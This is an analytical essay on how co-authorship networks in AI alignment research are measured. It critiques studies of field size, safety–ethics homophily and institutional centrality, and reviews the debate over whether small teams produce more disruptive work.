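# How collaboration network structure shapes progress in AI alignment research

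## Collaboration networks and how scientific progress is measured

A co-authorship network represents each researcher as a point and draws a line between any two who have published together. Mathematicians first drew such networks partly for fun. A person's Erdős number counts the co-authorship steps between that person and Paul Erdős, who published at least 1,401 papers (Newman, 2000, *Who is the best connected scientist?*). Physicists, sociologists and economists have since used these networks to study whether the way researchers group themselves affects what they find out. The question matters in practice for AI alignment, a small and fast-growing field whose members work in company labs, universities and nonprofits, or on their own.

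Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Many datasets use the wider label "AI safety" instead. The field has few settled methods. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 85 papers, dates the start of serious publishing to about 2015 and describes a literature that still consists largely of new techniques and proposals for how to think about the problem. Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings of the word: an aligned system reliably does the task people give it, avoids worsening harmful social trends, or does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject, such as losing control to it. These aims can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation wants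 a chatbot to make fewer factual errors, while someone worried about takeover may object that the same fix makes the system more capable without making it safer. New people also keep joining the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and nearly four in five of the 20,690 authors appear on only one paper. This count does not separate authors starting a career in the field from those who published once and left.

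### A network built from three papers

Suppose six researchers write three papers. Ana, Ben and Chen, who all work on safety, write the first. Chen writes the second with Dara, who works on AI ethics. Eli and Fay, also ethics researchers, write the third.

The first paper adds three lines, called edges, to the map (Ana–Ben, Ana–Chen, Ben–Chen), and each of the other papers adds one. Six people could form fifteen pairs, and five of those pairs have an edge, so the network's density is one third. A component is a set of people who are all linked to each other, directly or through co-authors, and to no one outside the set. Ana, Ben, Chen and Dara form one component, and Eli and Fay form another. Homophily is the share of edges that join people in the same group, which here is four out of five, or 80%.

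The shortest paths from Ana to Dara and from Ben to Dara both run through Chen. Betweenness counts the shortest paths that run through a person. If paths that begin or end with that person are left out, Chen scores two and everybody else scores zero. Chen is also a broker, someone who links groups that otherwise have few or no ties. If Chen left the field, Dara would have no connection to anyone. A person's position in the network has little to do with their output. Newman mentions the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who published 644 papers, 643 of them alone, and has no path to Erdős.

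Collaboration networks vary in how connected they are. In most of the networks Newman built from papers published from 1995 to 1999, one giant component held more than 80% of the authors. In computer science it held only 57%, which Newman attributed to incomplete data. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, found much more fragmentation in research on human–AI teams, a topic that took off only in the 2020s. Its 2,860 authors fell into 475 components, the largest of which held 19% of them. Part of this difference is probably an artefact of the search, which covered a single topic, so two people who had co-written papers on something else can appear unconnected. Zhou and Karaman also treat the network's density of 0.002 as a sign of fragmentation, but this is weak evidence because each researcher can have only so many co-authors, and density therefore tends to fall as a field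 grows.

### What chance alone would produce

Whether 80% homophily is high depends on what the figure would be if group membership played no part. This can be estimated with a null model, which is a randomised version of the network. The simplest kind keeps every edge and reassigns the group labels at random. Three safety labels and three ethics labels can be assigned in twenty ways, and on average two of the five edges join people of the same group, which is 40%. The invented network has double that. But two of the twenty assignments give four matching edges, so a result this strong would occur by chance one time in ten, and six people are too few to conclude anything.

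Another kind of null model keeps each person's number of co-authors but rewires the edges at random, to test whether a pattern arises just because some people have many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller ran both kinds. In their data, the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was 52.9% when they shuffled the labels and 38.3% when they rewired the edges. So most of the concentration would be there however one split these authors into two groups, and the actual split between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points.

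A familiar finding can also disappear when it is tested against a null model. Some earlier studies reported that male scientists tend to co-author with other men. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) compared same-gender collaboration in computer science with a randomised model that accounted for how many co-authors each person had, and found no significant excess for men or for women. Either the earlier studies lacked the right comparison or computer science is different. Same-race collaboration among White, East Asian and Indian researchers did stay above chance.

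Newman's own example is clustering, or how often two co-authors of the same person have also written together. Any three-author paper creates a closed triangle, as Ana, Ben and Chen's did, even if no author introduced the other two. A random model that included only this effect reproduced about half of the clustering in the real networks. The other half needs a social explanation, and Newman thought a shared workplace was the most likely one.

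### What co-authorship misses

All these measures assume that an edge means two people worked together and that a missing edge means they did not. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about who had contributed what to their work. About half of the collaborations left no public trace and about a third were mentioned only in the acknowledgements, which leaves roughly one in six that led to co-authorship. Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, had already warned that co-authorship is at best a partial indicator of collaboration.

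The gap also varies by field. Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *The sum of it all*, searched the acknowledgements of about a million papers from 2015 for people thanked by name. The average physics paper had 10.7 authors and thanked about one person, whereas in biology about a third of all contributors appeared only in the acknowledgements. Counting authors and acknowledged people together greatly reduced the differences in team size between disciplines, so a team that looks small by its author count may be a large team in a field with stricter customs about authorship.

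Author lists can also overstate collaboration. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016), in *What is co-authorship?*, point out that people are listed for many reasons other than collaboration, and Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a paper that credited one author with driving the car during data collection. Newman counted an average of 173 co-authors per person in high-energy physics over five years, more than anyone is likely to know well.

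This kind of undercounting probably affects alignment research more than most fields, though that is an inference, since Laudel did not interview alignment researchers. Much of the field's argument takes place on the Alignment Forum, a public website where researchers post ideas and results, but a commenter who finds a fatal flaw in a proposal there gains no edge in the network. A mentor who meets a trainee every week may be thanked in the acknowledgements rather than listed as an author. Research that a company keeps private produces no edges. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, counts forum posts as research output alongside papers, but it leaves out private documents and chat servers and admits to being "off by some additional unknown factor". Roytburg and Miller include only conference proceedings, not journals or preprints, and their author network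 drops everyone with a single paper.

### Five yardsticks of progress

To say that one kind of team does better than another, a study needs some way to score the work. Five yardsticks recur.

Citation counts measure how often later researchers refer to a paper. They are easy to collect, but they include attention of any kind, even criticism. Scores for unusual combinations are higher when a paper draws on sources that few others have combined, often judged by the journals in its reference list. The disruption index runs from −1 to +1 and is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. A low score indicates incremental work, which extends or consolidates an existing line of research and may be excellent. Replication tests whether other people get the same result when they repeat the work. Expert recognition covers prizes and surveys in which specialists name the papers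 they consider important.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compares two well-known physics papers that have similar numbers of citations but very different disruption scores. The paper proposing a model of self-organised criticality scores 0.86, in the top 1% of all papers, because most later researchers cite it without its sources. The paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate in the laboratory scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%, because people who cite it almost always cite Bose and Einstein as well. Yet it brought Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize in 2001. Nobel-winning papers on average rank among the most disruptive 2%, so its low score is a marked exception.

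A hypothetical alignment paper can get conflicting results on all five. Suppose it uses a technique from the psychology of lying to detect deceptive answers from a language model.

| Yardstick | What happens to the paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 400 in three years, many from surveys that list it in passing | High |
| Unusual combinations | Its references pair psychology journals with machine-learning conferences | High |
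| Disruption index | Nearly everyone who cites it also cites the older detection method it adapts | Low |
| Replication | Two other groups try it on newer models and do no better than chance | Fails |
| Expert recognition | Researchers worried about takeover call it a landmark; researchers who study social harms ignore it | Split |

A study that measures progress by citations would count a widely cited paper as a success even if its results failed to replicate, while a study that measures progress by replication would not. If large teams wrote more papers of this kind, the two studies would reach opposite conclusions about large teams.

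The split among experts is a particular difficulty for alignment because the three rival meanings that Jha and colleagues describe are all in use, so whoever picks the panel largely determines which work it favours. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a further ambiguity. Some writers call a system misaligned when it departs from a specified target, others when its effects turn out to be harmful. On the second usage, a technique that looked like progress in one year could stop looking like progress a few years later, even if nobody had found an error in the paper.

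### Why a correlation between teams and results may mislead

*Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration* (Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, 2015) reports that papers with more authors receive more citations and appear more often in high-impact journals. Researchers choose their teams, however, so this correlation may not mean that adding authors improves a paper. *Scientific Teamwork*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of 661 MIT scientists over three decades that treats collaboration as a choice each scientist makes every year. A scientist with a promising idea will find partners more easily, in which case the quality of the idea explains the size of the team. Money can also affect both team size and results. A rich lab hires more people and buys more computing time, and the computing time may be what improves the results.

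Topic also influences team size, which can make team size appear to affect novelty when it doesn't. For example, suppose small teams write 80 of 100 theory papers and 20 of 100 experimental papers, and large teams write the rest. If 20% of theory papers and 10% of experimental papers are novel, regardless of team size, small teams produce 18 novel papers out of 100 (16 theory and 2 experimental), while large teams produce 12 out of 100 (4 theory and 8 experimental). Small teams' papers are 50% more likely to be novel, but only because more of them are theory papers.

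Statistical controls remove some of this. Comparing theory papers only with theory papers would erase the false gap in the example. Wu and colleagues controlled for topic and year, and also compared each author's papers in small teams with the same author's papers in larger ones. The second comparison removes lasting differences between people, such as talent, but not differences between one person's projects. If a researcher takes a risky idea to a trusted friend and a safe one to a big consortium, the small team will look bolder because it started with the riskier idea.

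A randomised trial addresses the cause of the problem. When a lottery decides who works with whom, ambitious people, fashionable topics and rich labs end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any later difference in results then comes from either the teams or chance, and statisticians can estimate the size of chance effects. But few scientists would let a lottery choose their partners for a three-year project, so an experimenter may have to randomise something smaller, such as an introduction, and record a more immediate outcome, such as whether two people apply for a grant together.

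In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of random assignment. For example, when a university moves two departments into one building, researchers can compare the people brought together by the move with similar people who stayed where they were. This works only if the event affected the research solely through collaboration, but a new building may also have better equipment.

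## Who works with whom in alignment research

### How many people, in how many organisations

No one keeps a register of alignment researchers, so every estimate of the field's size relies on a list that someone has compiled. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the organisations known for technical AI safety research and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on it. The total was about 600 people in just under 70 organisations, double the 300 McAleese had estimated in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

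These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, then made "an intuitive guess". For the large AI companies, McAleese relied mainly on their research agendas and papers, and estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

Several readers thought the count was too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, estimated its technical staff at 18, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. This reader also objected, and McAleese agreed, that the method finds only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses a professor who works on safety full time in an ordinary computer science department.

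A reader also objected that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up between the 2022 and 2025 posts. The estimate for 2016, for instance, rose from under 50 researchers to over 100. The reader argued that if each year's count misses people who only come to light later, the 2025 count is probably 50–100% too low as well, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. But McAleese had also changed the method. In 2022, McAleese assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. The 2025 method uses each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. That change raises the early figures even if nobody was missed, and it probably makes McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, too low.

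At that rate there would be about 730 people by late 2026, but the evidence from 2026 is patchy. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, records 24 new organisations in 2024 and only 7 in 2025. Founding may have slowed, or the newest small groups may not have been noticed yet. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, whereas McAleese counted 90 at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The difference may be due more to which jobs count as safety work than to hiring.

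The total depends far more on how the field is defined than on a few missing staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022. It included work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, and the most productive institutions were mostly universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. Even with a narrower definition, Roytburg and Miller found 1,233 people who had written at least two papers that matched only safety keywords in the twelve conferences they searched, about twice McAleese's total. The number of papers also grew faster than the number of staff. Roytburg and Miller found 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, an increase of about 38% a year. This is partly because the conferences grew, and probably also because of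 papers by researchers who have never worked at a dedicated safety organisation.

McAleese's table is more useful for showing how organisations in the field vary in size than for its total. Sorting its 66 active organisations by size gives the following.

| Full-time technical staff | Organisations | Share of organisations | People | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 38 | 58% | 128 | 21% |
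| 6–10 | 13 | 20% | 117 | 19% |
| 11–20 | 9 | 14% | 149 | 25% |
| More than 20 | 6 | 9% | 210 | 35% |

More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer, but only about one person in five works in one of them. The median organisation has five technical staff, while the median researcher works in one with fifteen. The six largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), DeepMind (30), the research hackathon organiser Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29).

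The smallest entries include start-ups, research groups led by one professor, and a few people working alone. Many are new, and twelve of the fifteen organisations in the table that date from 2024 have five people or fewer. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes the same wave of tiny specialist groups, but it names many of the same organisations, so it may not be independent evidence.

### Small organisations, long author lists

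Alignment research organisations are small, but author lists suggest that the field's papers are written by larger teams. A group of social science PhD students at Columbia University, including Anna Thieser, collected 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025 for *What holds AI safety together?* (2026). The papers have 1,815 different authors, about nine per paper, from 363 institutions.

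The true average team size must be at least that high, because it counts someone who wrote three of the papers three times, while the total of 1,815 counts them only once. In the invented network of the previous section, the average team size is seven divided by three, or about 2.3, because Chen wrote two of the three papers and counts twice. Dividing the six people by three papers would give only two.

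Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 authors across 6,442 papers, so the papers average at least 3.2 authors each. They report that 4,564 of those authors wrote two or more papers, which raises the minimum average to 3.9, because the author lists must contain at least 25,254 names, counting repeats.

A field of five-person organisations produces nine-author papers partly because people write with outsiders. Each of the 363 institutions appears on at least one of the 200 papers, so the papers average at least 1.8 institutions each. A few papers with very long author lists may account for much of the remaining gap. If 190 papers had five authors each and ten had ninety, the average would be 9.25, although nearly all the papers came from small teams. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did find preprints with more than 60 authors.

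Kirchner and colleagues gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum but only 707 alignment preprints. Most of the posts had either a single author or a team of fewer than five. This is partly because the forum did not let all its users list several authors until 2019. But theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints, so a corpus limited to papers will underrepresent theorists who work alone. Teams in the field as a whole are therefore probably smaller than the figures of nine and four authors suggest. A study of whether small teams do more novel alignment work would need to count authors, because an organisation's headcount is a poor substitute.

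### A canon in one piece

The Columbia students chose their 200 papers by hand. They began with landmark papers, then followed discussions on X, the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, and searched Google Scholar for more work by prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the materials recommended by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. They wanted the papers that people in the field regard as its canon rather than a representative sample.

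Papers with long author lists can dominate a network like this, because two authors make one pair, five make ten, and fifty make 1,225. The students therefore gave each pair of authors on a paper a weight of 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of authors. The weight is 1 for two authors, 0.5 for five, and 1/7 for fifty, so the pairs on a five-author paper add up to 5 and those on a fifty-author paper add up to 175. The fifty-author paper then counts 35 times as much as the five-author paper, instead of the more than 120 times it would count without weights.

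The students call this Newman's weighting, but Newman divided by n−1 without taking the square root. Under Newman's formula, every author gets a total weight of 1 from each paper, however many co-authors there are. With the square root, an author gets 2 from the five-author paper and 7 from the fifty-author one, so people who write papers with many authors still look more collaborative.

The weights don't affect who is connected to whom. In this corpus, more than 95% of authors belong to a single connected component, as do 95.6% of institutions in a second network that links institutions. Within the author network's component, university authors and company authors form separate clusters.

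Some of this connectedness comes from the way the students searched. Looking up more papers by prominent researchers adds papers that share an author with something already on the list. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their corpus partly for this reason. They thought the only practical way to find all the relevant preprints would be to follow connections between authors, which would distort any measurement of those connections.

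#### The people in the middle

The students' main claim is that a small group of people with more than one affiliation holds the network together. These people, who list different institutions on different papers, make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most changed sector mid-career rather than moving from a doctorate into a company.

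The two percentages are consistent only if far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors lie above the 75th percentile. A full quarter would be 454 people, and 60% of those is 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. So few authors can lie above the 75th percentile when most are tied at zero, which is very likely the case here. Anyone with a single paper has a betweenness of exactly zero, because their co-authors are all linked to one another directly and no shortest path between them runs through that person.

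The same fact weakens the claim. An author needs at least two papers in the corpus both to have betweenness above zero and to be listed under different institutions on different papers. Prolific authors will therefore tend to have both high betweenness and several affiliations, even if changing jobs does nothing to connect people. Comparing authors who have the same number of papers would test this, but the students report no such comparison. It is still quite plausible that people who move between universities and companies carry their contacts with them. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology conference in August 2026, makes the same point about researchers with "hybrid credentials", but it appears to describe the same project and so adds no separate support.

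#### Where the company labs sit

In the network of institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have more papers than any other institution. Yet they rank well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners also score high. The students who analyzed the network conclude that the labs are more insular than the universities.

Much of this comes from how the network treats internal work. A paper written entirely inside one company adds to the company's output but creates no tie to another institution. When two institutions share a paper, the tie has a weight of ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. Five authors from each side give ln 26, or about 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give ln 10, or about 2.3. A lab will therefore have many papers but weak ties if it publishes a lot by itself and otherwise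 adds just one outside adviser to a long list of its own staff.

Eigenvector centrality also favours members of a large, dense group. Universities co-author papers with one another, which raises all their scores. A lab with as many outside partners as a university could rank lower because its partners were less well connected. The labs' low ranking is therefore good evidence that they are outside the dense core of universities, but weaker evidence that they avoid working with outsiders.

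Another of the students' results suggests that different types of institution do mix. They report an assortativity of 0.087, where 1 would mean that institutions link only to others of the same type and 0 is what chance would give. This result and the separate clusters of university and company authors could both hold if most people write mainly with their immediate colleagues. Those ties dominate the map of authors but don't appear on the map of institutions, which shows only links between organisations.

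#### The missing fellowship papers

The students published their results and asked for corrections. The most serious objection concerned training fellowships, nonprofit programmes that pair junior researchers with experienced mentors, usually from other institutions. A commenter pointed out that one of these programmes, MATS, lists about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole corpus, and that adding papers from similar programmes would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. The commenter also suggested that the outside mentors might explain why universities look so central.

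Suppose a doctoral student from Berkeley spends a summer on a fellowship with a mentor from Anthropic, and their paper lists Berkeley and Anthropic. The collaboration map then shows a tie between Berkeley and Anthropic but omits the fellowship programme that brought them together. If the student had listed the fellowship instead, the paper would have added a tie between the programme and Anthropic, and none for Berkeley.

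The students accepted that the centrality of universities might be an artefact of this kind. They said they would check how common it is and look for a way to show which of their authors with multiple affiliations are mentors or former fellows. Adding the missing papers would not be enough, because if their authors also list their universities, a larger corpus coded the same way would make universities look even more central.

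Other commenters wanted a much larger and less selective corpus. One noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out an early research agenda. Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated", and the students plan to repeat the analysis on a broader set. They also want to run it on another field, perhaps a different area of computer science. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether their findings are specific to AI safety. Computer vision research, for example, might also have universities at the center of the network and company labs at the edge.

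### Safety and ethics researchers at conferences

Roytburg and Miller studied how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched any of 114 safety phrases or 102 ethics phrases. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts, and discarded nearly half of the matches as irrelevant. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety phrases, 2,959 matched only ethics phrases, and 609 matched both. They classified authors by their papers. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, who make up the author network, 27% were purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed.

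Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that homophily in this network is 83.1%. They describe this as the share of collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Two of their other figures show how they arrived at it: 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. If there are 100 ties within safety, the first percentage implies about 36 ties between safety and ethics, and the second then implies about 77 within ethics. That puts 177 of the 213 ties, or 83.1%, within a group. This calculation leaves out ties between two mixed authors, although mixed authors make up half of the network.

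The 36 cross-group ties are also puzzling, because under the study's own definition a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together. A paper's keywords count for everyone who signs it. If a paper matches only safety phrases, none of its authors can be purely ethics, and if it matches any ethics phrase, none of them can be purely safety. The calculation must therefore use a looser label, perhaps one that assigns each mixed author to the nearer group.

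Even with a looser label, co-authors would tend to match if every paper were labelled "safety" or "ethics" by coin toss, because they share at least one paper and it counts towards both their labels. Roytburg and Miller found their result highly significant against a null model that shuffles labels among authors. But that shuffle breaks the link between co-authors and their shared papers, so it produces less matching than chance would. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. Without that correction, 83.1% probably overstates how strongly people prefer to work with their own camp.

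The study includes another network that avoids this problem, in which each point is a paper and a line joins two papers that share an author. The labels come from the text and the lines from the author lists, so neither determines the other. Homophily is 71.2%, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance, given nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers. This divide is real, but it shows that people who write about safety seldom also write about ethics, which is not quite the same as safety and ethics researchers avoiding each other as co-authors.

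#### How far apart the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs consisting of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five co-authorship steps. The figure would be 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, and they take the shortfall as evidence that something impedes collaboration between the groups.

Their appendix shows that the divide between safety and ethics researchers depends on how many steps are counted. Within three steps, pairs from the same group are more likely to be connected, at 4.1% of safety pairs and 2.3% of ethics pairs, compared with 1.8% of mixed pairs. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs are connected but only 15.0% of ethics pairs, a lower share than for mixed pairs. Within seven steps, the gap between groups is no longer statistically significant. So the two groups have few close ties, but at longer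 range the main difference is that safety researchers form a tighter network than ethics researchers.

#### What happens without the best-connected authors

More than half of the shortest paths between the groups pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, only slightly more than would with shuffled labels. To test how much connectivity depends on such people, Roytburg and Miller deleted the best-connected authors and measured it again. They report that it collapsed much faster than in the null models, and they call the link between the fields extremely fragile, but their own numbers do not support this.

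| Share of safety–ethics paths through | Authors removed | Observed | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1% of authors | 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1% of authors | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5% of authors | 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

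The top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes all of them and leaves none to carry paths, which would explain the drop to zero. The same drop occurs in both null models. For the top 5%, the figure falls less in the real network than in the random ones. After 200 authors are removed, it is still 58% of its original value, compared with 55% under shuffled labels and 24% with rewired ties.

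The abstract attributes more than 85% of all bridging connections to 5% of papers. The nearest figure in the study is the table's 88.1%, which is for the top 5% of *authors*. "Papers" looks like a slip, but it remains in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026. Whichever word is right, the figure is weak evidence of a divide, since it would be 86.4% even with shuffled labels.

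Deleting the 100 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, and deleting the top 400 raises it to 90.7%. The best-connected researchers thus hold more than their share of the ties between safety and ethics. Some may have deliberately sought collaborators across the divide, while others may simply have so many co-authors that a few were bound to come from the other side.

### Why the two maps look different

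The Columbia students found a community in which nearly everybody is connected, and Roytburg and Miller found a schism. These results are compatible because a single collaboration can join two groups into one component, while homophily depends on how many collaborations cross between them. If two connected groups of fifty people write only among themselves, and then one person from each group writes a paper together, all hundred people belong to a single component, but homophily is still close to 100%.

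The studies also group researchers differently. The Columbia corpus is a canon of AI safety, so it leaves out most ethics researchers, and the clusters noticed in it are universities and companies. Roytburg and Miller did not group people by employer. A safety researcher at DeepMind who writes only with safety researchers at Oxford would count as a link between sectors in the Columbia network but as insular in Roytburg and Miller's.

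Leaving out ethics does not fully explain the contrast. Only 40.0% of pairs of *safety* researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network can reach each other in seven steps. That looks much looser than a network with 95% of its authors in one component, even allowing for pairs connected by longer routes.

The way each team gathered its papers probably explains most of the remaining difference. A paper with nine authors is more likely than one with four to share an author with another paper in the set. The students also covered eleven years rather than six, which gave people more time to form ties, and their searches favoured prominent researchers, who have many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller included no journals or preprints, so two people who had worked together only on a preprint appear unconnected. The canon therefore tends to exaggerate how connected the field is, and the conference data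 tend to understate it.

Roytburg and Miller excluded everyone with a single paper, but this did not break their network into pieces. No shortest path between other people runs through someone with only one paper, so removing such people cannot separate anyone else. If anything, the exclusion makes the network look more connected, because groups that published only once disappear from it.

Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so someone could check how much of the difference comes from the choice of papers by keeping only the conference safety papers by the most prominent authors and seeing whether the fragments merge into a single component like the students'.

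## Do small teams produce more novel work?

The claim that small teams do the most original research rests mainly on a 2019 study by Wu and colleagues of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Work by larger teams tended to score lower on the disruption index. Several groups have since argued about whether the difference is real, and in October 2026 two researchers at Princeton reported that larger teams are more disruptive. Much of the argument is about how a long reference list affects a paper's score.

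### How the disruption index works

Scoring a paper means counting three kinds of later paper. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The disruption index is

(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose an alignment paper has 40 citations and only two references, a well-known paper on training language models and an obscure one from psychology. Of the 40 citing papers, 30 also cite the well-known reference, and two of those 30 cite the obscure one too. The other 10 cite neither. Another 100 papers cite the well-known reference but not the alignment paper, and three more cite only the obscure one. So N_F is 10, N_B is 30 and N_R is 103, and the score is −20/143, or about −0.14. The paper counts as mildly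 developmental because three-quarters of the papers that cite it also cite at least one of its references.

The obscure reference hardly affects this result. Without it, the score would be −20/140, which also rounds to −0.14. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) shows that this is typical. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference had on average 40% of all the citations that went to a paper's references, so the index mainly compares a paper with its most popular source. The median paper's top reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper, which makes N_R very large and the score very close to zero, with a median of about −0.0001.

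### The small-team advantage in 2019

Wu and colleagues could score only the works in their collection that had citations, which were about 24 million papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects. For software, they counted copying another project's code as citing it. Average disruption fell as team size grew in all three groups. Papers by fifty authors ranked about 70 percentiles lower in disruption than papers by one author.

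The gap was also large for the most disruptive papers. The top 5% for disruption included 8.6% of papers by solo authors but only 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. Yet teams of ten were 50% more likely than average to write a paper in the top 5% for citations.

Wu and colleagues also found that disruption fell as team size grew when they compared papers by the same person, using data on 38 million authors. But people may take different projects to different teams, and the comparison relies on software to match papers to authors. In one check, about a fifth of the software's matches were wrong.

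Wu and colleagues' main explanation is that small teams look for ideas in different places. Solo authors and small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams cited recent successes. They also suggest that a large team needs steady funding and results, so failure hurts it more. Evans compares large teams' work to "blockbuster sequels" in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*.

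One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Among 477,702 papers that acknowledged major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. If being small were enough to make a team bolder, funded small teams should be bolder too. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious grant reviewers, or the need to stick to a funded plan, may remove the advantage. Another possibility is that unfunded small teams differ from funded ones in ways unrelated to size, such as writing more essays and short comments.

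The pattern held in most disciplines, but computer science and engineering were consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their database, which covers journals, whereas computer scientists publish mostly at conferences. That may be right, but it means the study provides little evidence about the discipline closest to alignment. The result also changed when they measured novelty by unusual combinations of sources instead of by disruption. Scores then rose slowly until teams reached about ten authors and fell sharply after that. Since 98% of papers have ten authors or fewer, larger teams looked slightly *more* novel over most of the range.

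### How large is the difference?

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that disruption scores fall over time for reasons unrelated to originality. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Each additional reference adds papers to N_R, which pushes the score towards zero. Teams grew over the same decades, so team size and disruption would appear related even if neither affected the other.

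The journal *PNAS* allows a test of this because in 2011 it began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format. Those articles were similar to the others in team size and citations but had 39% more references. The longer articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for year, citations and number of references. Disruption now rose very weakly with team size, and teams of 25 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two. Petersen and colleagues also object to the 2019 study's use of percentiles. Almost all papers score close to zero, so a trivial change in score can move a paper past millions of others, and even a fall of 70 percentiles may reflect a tiny difference.

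Petersen and colleagues calculated disruption scores using citations from a paper's first five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this is too short, because small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. They ran the same statistical model on papers of different ages and found that large teams had a small advantage at five years, but a disadvantage once papers had ten years or more to collect citations. They found the same reversal when they compared a short and a long window for the same 676,831 papers from 2005.

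Both sides had made several choices at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, therefore ran all 320 combinations of the main options on the same 108,322 papers. They reproduced both results, with small teams significantly more disruptive in 222 combinations and large teams in 38.

The length of the citation window mattered little, and longer windows, if anything, favoured large teams, contrary to what Lin, Li and Wu had found. Three other choices mattered much more. Comparing papers by the same author favoured small teams, adjusting for citations favoured large ones, and switching between versions of the index could change the estimate by more than the entire effect in Petersen and colleagues' model.

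Leibel and Bornmann then excluded the models they considered unsound, including all those that used a five-year window, did not compare papers by the same author or left out citation counts. Of the 60 that remained, 58 showed a significant advantage for small teams and none showed one for large teams. This matches the direction of the 2019 result, but the effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the disruption score by about 5% of a standard deviation. By comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruption scored 30% of a standard deviation above the median author. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally.

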